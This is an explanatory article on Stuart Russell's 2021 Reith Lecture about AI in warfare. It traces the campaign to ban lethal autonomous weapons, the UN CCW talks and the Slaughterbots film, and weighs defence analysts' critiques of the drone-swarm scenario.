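# Stuart Russell's Reith Lecture on AI in warfare and autonomous weapons

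## What was the lecture, and what campaign did it come from?

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon can locate, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the best-known people urging them to agree on a ban. He made that case to a national audience in late 2021, in one of that year's BBC Reith Lectures.

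The Reith Lectures are radio talks for a general audience that the BBC has broadcast nearly every year since 1948. They are named after John Reith, its first director-general. Russell was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley. AI students already knew him from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme.

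Russell gave four lectures in four cities under the title "Living With Artificial Intelligence". He delivered the second, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare", in the Whitworth Hall, Manchester, on 3 November 2021, and the BBC broadcast it on 8 December. By Keith Scott's timing in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Russell speaks for almost 43 minutes of a programme lasting just under an hour. The rest goes to the chair, the broadcaster Anita Anand, and ten questioners. They included an air commodore from the Ministry of Defence and the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research arm, so the military side was heard, though each had less than two minutes. Scott complains that the BBC had handed the subject to a campaigner.

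Russell argued that weapons able to find and kill people without supervision are already available, and that the world needs a system of global control over them. The BBC's programme summary, which Day's *AI in Warfare* quotes above notes from a discussion group, contrasts the hope that AI will spare civilians with the fear of killing "on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki". It also raises the question of whether machines could fight future wars among themselves, or whether one side would still surrender only when its real losses became unacceptable. In his published writing, Russell clearly rejects the first possibility, arguing that if bloodless contests could settle wars, so could tiddlywinks. His central fear, in both the lecture and the campaign behind it, is that a weapon needing no operator can become a weapon of mass destruction, because one person can launch any number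 of them.

### Autonomy in the sense of a chess program

In ordinary speech, autonomy suggests a will of one's own, and Russell has spent years trying to keep that meaning out of the debate over autonomous weapons. He compares such a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they don't choose its moves. The game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before, and the program calculates from the board which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his spring 2022 article in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the comparison to weapons. People build and launch the weapon, but it selects targets, without consciousness or malice, based on what its camera picks up along the way, which the operator could not have known at launch.

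Some of the listeners whose discussion Day wrote up understandably thought this a weak notion of autonomy compared with the human kind. But a more demanding definition causes problems, and Russell's example is British policy. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the UK reserved the word "autonomous" for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent" and classed most of what other countries call autonomous weapons as merely automated. He complained that nothing meets such a definition (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A government that uses it can safely promise never to build autonomous weapons, since weapons that meet the definition may never exist. It can also decline to ban them on the ground that nobody can yet define them, as Michael Fallon did as defence secretary in 2016.

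Remotely piloted drones fall outside Russell's definition because a person flies them and decides when they attack. They may look identical to autonomous aircraft, but the distinction depends only on who or what picks the target. Missile defences also fall outside the definition. They pick their own targets, but those targets are missiles, so Russell calls such systems autonomous but not lethal. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the same article opens with weapons that attack "objects and people", and an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks or submarines targets vehicles with crews inside.

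Russell also does not want AI kept out of the armed forces. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that it can help in areas including surveillance, intelligence analysis, logistics, tactics and defensive weaponry. He has since added the detection of surprise attacks. He reminded the Lords committee that he had said in the Reith lecture that the morality of defence research in general was not his subject. He argued that people whose taxes pay a soldier to die for them can hardly claim the moral high ground by refusing to help protect that soldier. Scott nevertheless took him to want an end to all research in the field, which suggests that an audience can easily miss the distinction.

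### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, including new ones. One of its main rules, distinction, requires those who fight to tell civilians from combatants and not to attack civilians, so they may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Early critics of lethal autonomous weapons relied heavily on this rule. Human Rights Watch raised the case of a machine mistaking a child with a toy gun for a combatant, and in 2013 the UN investigator Christof Heyns warned that the weapons might prove indiscriminate.

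Russell now thinks this focus on accidents was a strategic mistake, because it led both sides to argue about accuracy rather than about what the weapons would do to warfare and to the balance of power between states and non-state armed groups, such as militias or terrorist organisations. But it did get states to take up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

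The CCW has 128 parties, who meet in Geneva. They have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014, and from 2017 they did so through a Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text for the full membership to consider. A review conference makes the larger decisions about every five years. Decisions require consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). For example, at the latest review conference, in November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties settled for two more years of work on an instrument of uncertain legal status.

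Despite needing consensus, the experts provisionally agreed in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Red Cross called the definition in a later draft "workable and principled" (ICRC, 2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026). The definition is close to the chess-program test Russell had brought to Geneva eleven years before, but the experts wrote "a target" where he says human targets, so his exemption for missile defences does not follow from that wording alone.

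### From an email to an open letter

Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask him to support a new campaign against "killer robots". He already sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He found the email puzzling because Human Rights Watch had spent four decades on atrocities committed by people. He replied that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct, including a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". He thought any normal person would accept this rule, and he admits that he had a lot to learn about diplomacy.

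In April 2015 Russell addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an expert on AI. He had to explain what autonomy meant, say whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them. He disagreed with his allies about feasibility. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners said the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

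He doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway governments that did not trust each other to have either, so he appealed to self-interest instead, arguing that cheap weapons of mass destruction would be a disaster for the security of the states whose diplomats were in the room. By his account in Issues in Science and Technology, this made him extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He suspects that those two governments wanted to keep their military lead over any enemy who might develop AI weapons.

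An open letter followed within months. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised it. Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it at the end of July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and expressly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades. They feared that an arms race would make these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power and, before long, for terrorists and warlords. They also acknowledged a professional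 interest in avoiding a public backlash against AI, just as chemists do not want chemical weapons to tarnish chemistry.

At the launch, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Russell later gives figures of 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and says the researchers include almost the entire leadership of the field. The counter on the institute's page stands at 34,378. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* says that the "entire AI industry" opposes these weapons, a claim that deserves some caution. The signatures are good evidence of what many leading researchers feared in 2015, but weaker evidence of how armies would use the weapons, because the signatories had no special expertise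 on that question.

### *Slaughterbots*

The letter made headlines, and Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House, but he concluded that officials were still not taking in the argument. He became convinced of this in 2016 at West Point, the US Army's academy, when a senior American defence official announced that the department had listened carefully to the objections and that its experts saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the software in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. Russell recalled in the interview with AI2050 that the official was "deadly serious", though no one in the campaign had been worried about Skynet.

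Newspapers had encouraged the confusion by illustrating almost any article on the subject with a picture of a Terminator. Russell thought this misled readers into believing that the weapons were science fiction and that the danger was a machine that becomes conscious and hates people. He wanted to replace that picture with a different one. He had just seen an effective short film about video game addiction, so he wrote a one-page treatment for his own film and took it to Space Digital, a production company in Manchester. The writers there kept little of it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production.

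The result, *Slaughterbots*, is under eight minutes long and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms manufacturer shows off a palm-sized drone on stage, as if at a product launch, and describes how buyers can use it in selective mass attacks. The other follows a series of atrocities against members of the US Congress and university students, including hundreds in Edinburgh, for which nobody claims responsibility. Russell himself then appears and tells viewers that they can still prevent this future. The drones are entirely computer-generated, but many of his colleagues in AI thought the executive's presentation was real.

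The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. The Russian ambassador responded angrily to Russell's presentation, asking why the meeting was discussing science fiction and insisting that such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". A few weeks later, Russell told Crowder that a crash wartime programme would need less than two years. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Russell meant the miniature, mass-produced drone in the film and the ambassador may have meant autonomous weapons in general.

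The film did very well outside the conference room. Russell puts its audience at about 75 million views, and a CNN article called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, was among those who found the scenario unconvincing. Russell reports that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in the press, and he told the Lords in 2023 that editors had mostly stopped using the old picture. He is the only source for this change. He has also pressed newspapers directly, telling Fortson that he refuses interviews until the newspaper promises not to use a Terminator.

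Russell mentioned *Slaughterbots* in his Manchester lecture, and a sequel had come out by the time the BBC broadcast the talk. The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, ahead of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December, according to its *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, says the sequel depicts a future in which autonomous weapons have become the tool of choice for groups well beyond the military. The conference opened five days after the lecture was broadcast and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

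## How could small drones become a weapon of mass destruction?

According to the World Socialist Movement's short summary of Russell's Manchester lecture, the biggest drawback of lethal autonomous weapons he raised was that cheap ones would eventually be available to everyone. He explains this fear most fully in Issues in Science and Technology, starting with size. A tank or an attack helicopter has to be large enough to carry its crew. Without people aboard, Russell argues, the unit that does the killing can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile. He pictures a quadcopter, a four-rotor aircraft, smaller than a tin of shoe polish.

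This first step doesn't require AI, since a remotely piloted drone has nobody on board either. Russell told the AI company Zeta Alpha in February 2023 that he had bought his children radio-controlled quadcopters an inch across for about $2.50 each. AI matters at the next step, which removes the pilot on the ground. Russell has heard that a large military drone can need up to 15 people, counting launch, maintenance and targeting. Even with one pilot per drone, an army would have to train a million pilots to fly a million small drones at once, but if the drones find their own targets, it only has to buy the drones.

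Computer scientists call this property scalability. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell explains it using Google as an example, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers, not staff. He thinks a weapon with the same property is a weapon of mass destruction, because one person or a small group could launch "as many weapons as they can afford", as he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). Kallenborn, who researches drone swarms and unconventional weapons, agrees that the need for human operators limits scale. He says a security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors, but a battle is far too busy for that.

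Russell also told the committee that autonomy brings no particular advantage at small scale. An armed group that converts a few civilian drones would do better with human pilots, at least for the foreseeable future. His argument that small drones could become a weapon of mass destruction therefore depends on mass production.

### A million in a container

Russell suggests that a regular shipping container could hold a million of these weapons, in a scenario he calls speculative. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each weapon would have 67 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube four centimetres across, with no room for packing. That is just about possible for the shoe-polish quadcopter but not for anything much bigger. Russell describes one Turkish model already on sale as the size of a football, and a container could hold only about 12,000 drones of that size.

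Russell imagines that the weapons could become as cheap as landmines, which sell for about £6, so a million would cost £6 million. This comparison is not an estimate of manufacturing costs, because a landmine has no motors, camera or processor. The price also leaves out storage, transport and launch. If each weapon cost £600, a million would cost £600 million, and £6 million would buy only 10,000. A state could still afford a million at that price, but very few armed groups could. Kallenborn cites estimates that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had resources of around a billion dollars, but the cult was exceptionally rich.

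Building a million drones is more plausible now than it was in 2015, when Russell wrote in *Nature* that one could expect "platforms deployed in the millions" (quoted in Mather's *Rise of the killer machines*). Ukraine now makes about eight million drones a year, according to RUSI's *The Future of War*, so it makes a million in less than seven weeks. However, these are not the miniature autonomous weapons Russell had in mind.

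The weapons also would not have to be very reliable. Russell says a self-driving car must work 99.999999% of the time, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards. An attacker worried about failures can send three weapons at each target instead of one. If each has a 20% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. However, a million weapons sent in threes can go after only about 333,000 people.

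It is a strong assumption that identical machines running identical software would fail independently. Russell himself told the Lords that someone who knew a weapon's recognition algorithm could print a pattern on a tank that made the algorithm classify the tank as an ostrich or a penguin. The same pattern would work on the second and third weapons as easily as on the first. If a shared weakness like this caused all the failures, three weapons would succeed no more often than one, which succeeds 80% of the time.

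If some failures are shared and others are independent, the result falls in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a defence or software fault stops every weapon at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If a single weapon still succeeds 80% of the time, at least one of three succeeds about 90% of the time, and sending more can't raise that figure above 90%. Communication between the drones can also spread mistakes. Kallenborn warns that if one drone makes a mistake and shares it with a swarm of 10,000, all 10,000 have made it. He was worried about the people they might hit by mistake, but an error that spreads could also ruin the attack.

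Sending three weapons also raises the risk of killing the wrong person. If each had a 1% chance of killing a bystander, three would have nearly a 3% chance. Armed forces that want to obey the law would have to consider that risk, but someone planning a massacre might not.

### Choosing the victims

Nuclear weapons kill everyone within range, but Russell thinks a drone swarm could kill selectively. Its owners might program it to kill all males in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or all members of an ethnic or religious group. Software can estimate a person's age and sex from camera images but often can't identify their religion, so a swarm sent after a religious group would make many mistakes. Those mistakes probably wouldn't deter an attacker, because people who commit genocide have seldom insisted on identifying their victims accurately.

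A drone swarm would leave no radioactive crater and would not ruin buildings or other valuable property. Russell points out in the podcast that an intact city under the attacker's control is one of the best outcomes a war can bring. He adds that a large swarm might control a city the size of New York by killing a small number of selected people and then staying as a threat to everyone else. This would make it more useful than a nuclear bomb to an attacker who wants territory or obedience.

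Russell considers it self-evident that a weapon that lets somebody type a command and wipe out a million people is a weapon of mass destruction. Others reserve the term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he says he has met a lot of resistance to widening it. Kallenborn also calls drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, but partly because he expects large swarms to be hard to control. He argues that the traditional weapons in this class also do great harm that their users can't control, as when the wind blows a chemical agent towards civilians. A swarm could hardly be precise enough to pick out one ethnic group and too hard to control at the same time, but either would be disastrous for the people it attacked.

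Russell also argues that the killing could grow gradually. Drawing on other writers, he says a conflict could move from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand "with no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed". Even the smallest nuclear attack would be unmistakable, and governments can threaten in advance to respond to it. They would find it much harder to set the number of drones that should trigger a response, and an attacker could add a few more each time to see whether they respond.

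### The benefits claimed for autonomy

Scott complains that the lecture left out ways AI might save lives, such as modelling a battle beforehand so that the conflict ends sooner with fewer deaths. This is a fair criticism of a talk about AI in warfare in general. But a planning tool doesn't need to choose whom to kill, so Russell can accept the benefit without changing his view of autonomous weapons. He only has to answer the claims made for the weapons themselves.

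Russell rejects the idea that robots could fight other robots while people stay at home. Losing a baseball game, he says, would not persuade him to pay the winner eternal tribute or let the winner enslave his population. He would submit only if he had no physical choice, because the enemy had destroyed his defences and begun killing his people. On this view, a war ends when at least one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, and a battle between machines only decides which side can go on to inflict them. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* also predicts that such battles would be unpredictable and more likely to kill civilians than to produce bloodless wars.

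The reply is a little too sweeping. A government whose machines have all lost might surrender before the killing starts, just as governments have sometimes surrendered after losing an army. Russell says in the same podcast that the purpose of war is to make the other side do what you want, preferably without killing anyone. But the government would surrender only because the threat to its population was believable.

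Supporters of autonomous weapons also say that the weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way. Russell says they are committing the "sole ownership fallacy", his term for assuming that only one's own armed forces, and perhaps those of allies, will have the new weapons. He told the Lords committee that this was true for quite some time of Predator drones, the large American remotely piloted aircraft, which may be why people still assume it. But if the enemy has the weapons too, he said, one's own soldiers face the same danger as the enemy's. He pointed to Ukraine, where both sides use piloted drones. He thought these drones were probably raising casualties among soldiers and making trenches less protective.

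*The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) reports that fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than forty have them today, while over 65 non-state armed groups have some drone capability. That capability may be only a few converted toys, which is far less than a swarm. Russell expects small autonomous weapons to spread as assault rifles have, and says about 100 million AK-47s are outside government hands. Kallenborn thinks advanced swarms, which might include large ground vehicles, would spread less easily. Russell replies that he is talking about large numbers of small devices.

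The fallacy is a good reason not to expect lasting safety from these weapons, but it doesn't show that a country would be safer without them if its enemies had them. Russell accepts this. He told the Lords that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, Britain's policy of renouncing them while opposing a treaty was "one of military suicide", because it left enemies free to use them.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

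Russell calls the claim that autonomous weapons would protect civilians perhaps the most serious argument in their favour. American and British delegations in Geneva have said that automating target identification can make attacks faster, more precise and more accurate. For this to work, AI has to recognise legitimate targets better than people do. Russell thinks that was probably impossible in 2015 but that the technology has advanced since. In 2014, a British commission of retired air force officers, academics, engineers and ethicists concluded that nobody could program such weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. Its chair, writing in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, now says there is evidence from battlefields that AI can learn the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force, but still considers it an open question whether AI can also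 apply moral constraints.

Russell replies that the argument assumes armed forces will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often, against different targets and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 strikes by piloted drones kill two civilians each, or 200 in total. An autonomous weapon halves the deaths per strike, but because it needs no pilot, its owner carries out ten times as many strikes. Those 1,000 strikes would kill 1,000 civilians, five times the original number. Just doubling the number of strikes would cancel the benefit of halving the deaths per strike.

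Strikes may become more frequent. Russell argues that the United States would never have sent troops to fight in Pakistan, but drones allowed it to fight a limited conflict there for years with little political damage at home. The British government's defence review recommends AI and autonomy as part of making the armed forces "ten times more lethal", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*. A government with that aim is unlikely to use its new weapons as sparingly as before. Kallenborn, however, has never been very persuaded that drones make war more likely, and mentions a study in which states that used drones tended to be more careful. Russell agrees that it is too simple to say that drones lower the threshold for war, since war is a matter of degree.

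The calculation also leaves out what the extra strikes replace. If a commander sends autonomous drones instead of shelling a whole street, ten times as many drone strikes might still save lives. Russell has shown that accuracy alone can't settle the question, but nobody yet has the figures to tell which effect would be larger. He told the Lords that the promised precision "remains to be seen", and that piloted drones had harmed far more civilians than people had understood.

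### Was it a mistake to focus on accidents?

This also helps explain why Russell thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting. He told Zeta Alpha that, to an AI researcher, the claim that robots can't tell civilians from combatants is "sort of an insult", and that he reacted by betting that the field could solve the problem. An objection based on poor recognition weakens as recognition improves, and eventually supporters of the weapons can reverse it and say there is a moral duty to build them.

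Better recognition would also do nothing to prevent the attacks Russell fears most, because software that can reliably tell soldiers from schoolboys can also be instructed to look for schoolboys. He therefore thinks governments should decide whether small anti-personnel weapons ought to exist before they discuss how to use them responsibly. To show how little attention this argument had received, he told the Lords that until 2022 the US Congressional Research Service's guide to autonomous weapons listed the pros and cons without mentioning mass destruction. The guide may have left it out because the debate had focused on accidents, or because the Research Service found the argument unconvincing.

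Accidents have since become much harder to dismiss. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48, as they ran for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls this the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians. The drone had no link to an operator and was looking for fuel tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That category was fuel tanks, not people, so the drone arguably falls outside Russell's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and a campaign limited to weapons that target people could miss deaths like these.

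Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a gap in the law here, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose weapon kills in an unforeseeable way, with nobody watching, is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. Russell was less pessimistic about a related case. He told the Lords that if commanders know a weapon can't distinguish civilians from combatants, launching it is a deliberate decision to use an indiscriminate weapon. The two cases differ in what the commander could have known, which may be very hard to establish after the drone has destroyed itself.

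Russell's evidence to the Lords committee also supports the early campaigners. He said that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armed forces had introduced autonomous weapons, and that the delay was partly due to caution about breaking international humanitarian law. The American policymakers he met worried most about the violation Heyns had warned of in 2013, a weapon attacking civilians by mistake. By his own account, then, the argument about accidents had helped to slow the weapons' introduction, while his argument about mass destruction had not persuaded the American and British delegations in Geneva.

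## Do defence analysts find the swarm scenario credible?

Paul Scharre, the most prominent critic of *Slaughterbots*, agrees with Russell about what the technology can do but disagrees about how governments and terrorists would use it. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger. From 2009 to 2012 he led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, and he later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Within six weeks of the film's premiere, he responded with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He thought the film was very effective as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

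By his count the story relies on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He was especially scornful of the film's treatment of defences. He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. But he thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds.

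The film's plot depends on all four assumptions, because terrorists have to get hold of the weapons. Russell's broader fear depends only on mass production and weak defences, since a government could massacre people with its own drones. Suppose, for illustration, that the assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true would be about 6%, while the chance that the two behind Russell's fear are true would be 25%.

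Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in the same magazine in January 2018. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that countries may have an incentive to build large drone armies, that defending against drones is not easy, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and coordinate an attack with them. They contested the whole list and still thought it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

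Scharre ended the exchange about ten days later with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), which traced the dispute to "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". By then armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually swarms. But he did not think non-state actors were likely to get enough drones, or good enough ones, to justify calling them "weapons of mass destruction". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said a shift to swarming warfare was probably likely over the next several decades.

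Russell and Scharre disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Like Scharre, Russell doesn't expect terrorists to build a million drones. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the barrier was mass production. He fears that governments will remove that barrier by ordering the weapons openly. Scharre's forecast about non-state actors holds only as long as governments don't do this, or guard the weapons well if they do.

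### Which weapons would spread

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, 2024), the fullest British study of how such weapons might spread, divides them into three classes. O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge, working at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, reviewed published sources and interviewed three experts. Their definition is wider than Russell's because it includes weapons that attack only objects, such as the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radars.

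| Class | What it covers | Likelihood of spreading | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Homemade weapons using commercial technology | Very high, especially among non-state actors and weaker armed forces | Fragile and individually weak, but troublesome in large numbers and usable for isolated atrocities |
| Military off the shelf | Ready-made weapons for anyone with enough money | High, including among larger non-state actors | Greater, especially at scale, though they add to conventional weapons and don't replace them |
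| Boutique | Complex systems that cost billions to develop | Low beyond the wealthiest states | The most destabilising, particularly if they threaten nuclear forces |

Russell's swarm doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes. Each drone would be as cheap and simple as a homemade weapon, but only a state or a large manufacturer could produce a million of them. The swarm most closely matches the off-the-shelf class used at scale, which the study treats as likely to spread and to have serious effects.

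O'Neill and his co-authors doubt that availability alone will make armies buy autonomous weapons. The weapons must also offer what they call an adoption advantage, meaning that they do the job at least as well as people or existing weapons, cost less, and are easy enough to develop and use. Many armed forces already have something better. In Ukraine, Russian artillery has hit targets within five minutes of a drone spotting them, and most of that time goes on loading, aiming and the flight of the shell, so more autonomy would save little time. A swarm may also be less effective than an artillery barrage. Non-state actors have no such arsenal, so they have more to gain from autonomous weapons.

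This is a good argument about battles, but it carries less weight against Russell, who is worried about massacres. The study assesses risks to Western armed forces, and soldiers are harder targets than civilians. Smoke and camouflage can defeat a drone's camera, and blast fragments can break it. The study argues that small states and armed groups probably couldn't gather enough data to train good recognition software, except in "the most limited and permissive scenarios". A city street with no smoke, camouflage or air defence is much closer to such a scenario than a front line is. The study also accepts that simple weapons could be used for atrocities on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. That is far short of Russell's million, but it is still a serious risk.

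### Defending a city

A few weeks before Scharre's article appeared, Nicholas Weaver had reached almost the opposite conclusion about defences. He was a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a small company developing cheap autonomous drones. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver, 2017), he estimated that with a budget of $10 million he could produce the film's weapon for roughly $200 each. A million would cost about $200 million at that price, which is around 25 times the landmine price Russell uses.

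Weaver thought the weapons were inevitable, so he wanted governments to start work on protecting civilians from them. The Pentagon's research agency already had a programme to defend convoys against swarms. But police can't fire lasers or bullets across a crowded square, a city can't buy a million-dollar system for every public building, and nobody can put secret equipment in every police car. He wanted defences safe enough that a stray round would annoy or injure a bystander rather than kill them. He suggested that the National Science Foundation fund many small projects and that the Department of Homeland Security turn the promising ones into products.

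His argument exposes a weakness in the chicken-wire remark, since wire can protect a window but not people walking to work. Scharre's broader point, which he repeated to Breaking Defense, is that people will spend more on countermeasures as the threat grows. He is probably right, but the spending may come only after an attack. Breaking Defense compares a mass drone attack to the hijackings of 2001, as a tactic that might work only once.

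Larger numbers also favour the attacker. If a defence stops 90% of incoming drones, one or two of the 13 sent against the Russian base get through, but 1,000 get through from a swarm of 10,000. Defence can also cost more than the attack. If each interceptor costs $1,000 and each drone costs Weaver's $200, a defender who fires one interceptor per drone spends $10 million to stop a $2 million swarm. O'Neill and his co-authors agree that the cost of destroying these weapons puts the defender at a disadvantage, even when the weapons are fragile. RUSI's *The Proliferation Risk of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, from the launch of their study, adds that simple systems "can be countered", but that Western armed forces do not have enough defensive systems to do so.

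Russell told Popular Science, in *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, that people would probably invent countermeasures, such as an electromagnetic weapon or a cloud of counter-drones. Asked whether anything would work against millions of drones, he laughed and said: "I feel like we don't want to find out." That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't address Scharre's argument.

### Complaints about the lecture

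In his 2022 conference paper on the lecture, Scott, of De Montfort University, objected less to the swarm scenario than to the BBC's choice of speaker. By his count, Russell had 74% of the airtime, while the three defence figures in the audience had less than five minutes between them. They were Air Commodore David Rowland of the Ministry of Defence, Steven Meers of the ministry's research arm, and Keith Dear, director of AI innovation at Fujitsu Defence and National Security. Scott did not record what they argued.

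Lecturers usually do most of the talking, and Scott concedes that the BBC called the programme a lecture, not a debate. Scott's calculation also covers only that programme. In response to the lectures, BBC Radio 4 made a companion series, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, which included a defence specialist's view that the lecture itself lacked. For the episode on warfare, the presenters, Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry, invited Ulrike Franke, a specialist in the future of warfare at the European Council on Foreign Relations. According to the programme description, it "may not be technically unfeasible" for a despot to send a swarm to kill a list of people.

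Scott has a stronger case about the subject matter. The BBC had advertised a talk on AI in warfare, and he thinks AI will matter sooner in logistics. Combat troops made up 28% of the US Army in 1918 and only 11% of it in Iraq in 2005. AI could help the rest with maintenance, supplies, medical aid and driverless deliveries. It could also help commanders by listing their options, estimating how likely each possible result is, and comparing costs and benefits, though a person would still make the decision.

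None of this counts against the swarm scenario, and Russell has no objection to AI in logistics or planning. Scott also warns that refusing to research autonomous weapons would prevent research into how to combat them. Russell's exemption for defensive systems answers most of this objection, but perhaps not all, because engineers testing a defence against a swarm need something realistic to test it on.

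Scott bases his charge of naivety on the claim that "our adversaries will surely not be as punctilious" as Western armed forces. If he is right, though, the danger Russell describes becomes more likely. Scott notes Russell's remark that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had already been used in Libya, and he calls terrorist use of autonomous weapons a real threat, but he concludes that Russell may be discussing "a currently non-existent threat". These statements are consistent only if he means that swarms don't exist yet, even though single autonomous weapons do.

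### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case is weaker evidence than either man suggests. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that in Libya the year before, drones had pursued the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon involved in the attacks, and wrote that its users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in those attacks, or that one had killed anybody. The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the drone, said the Kargu-2 can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

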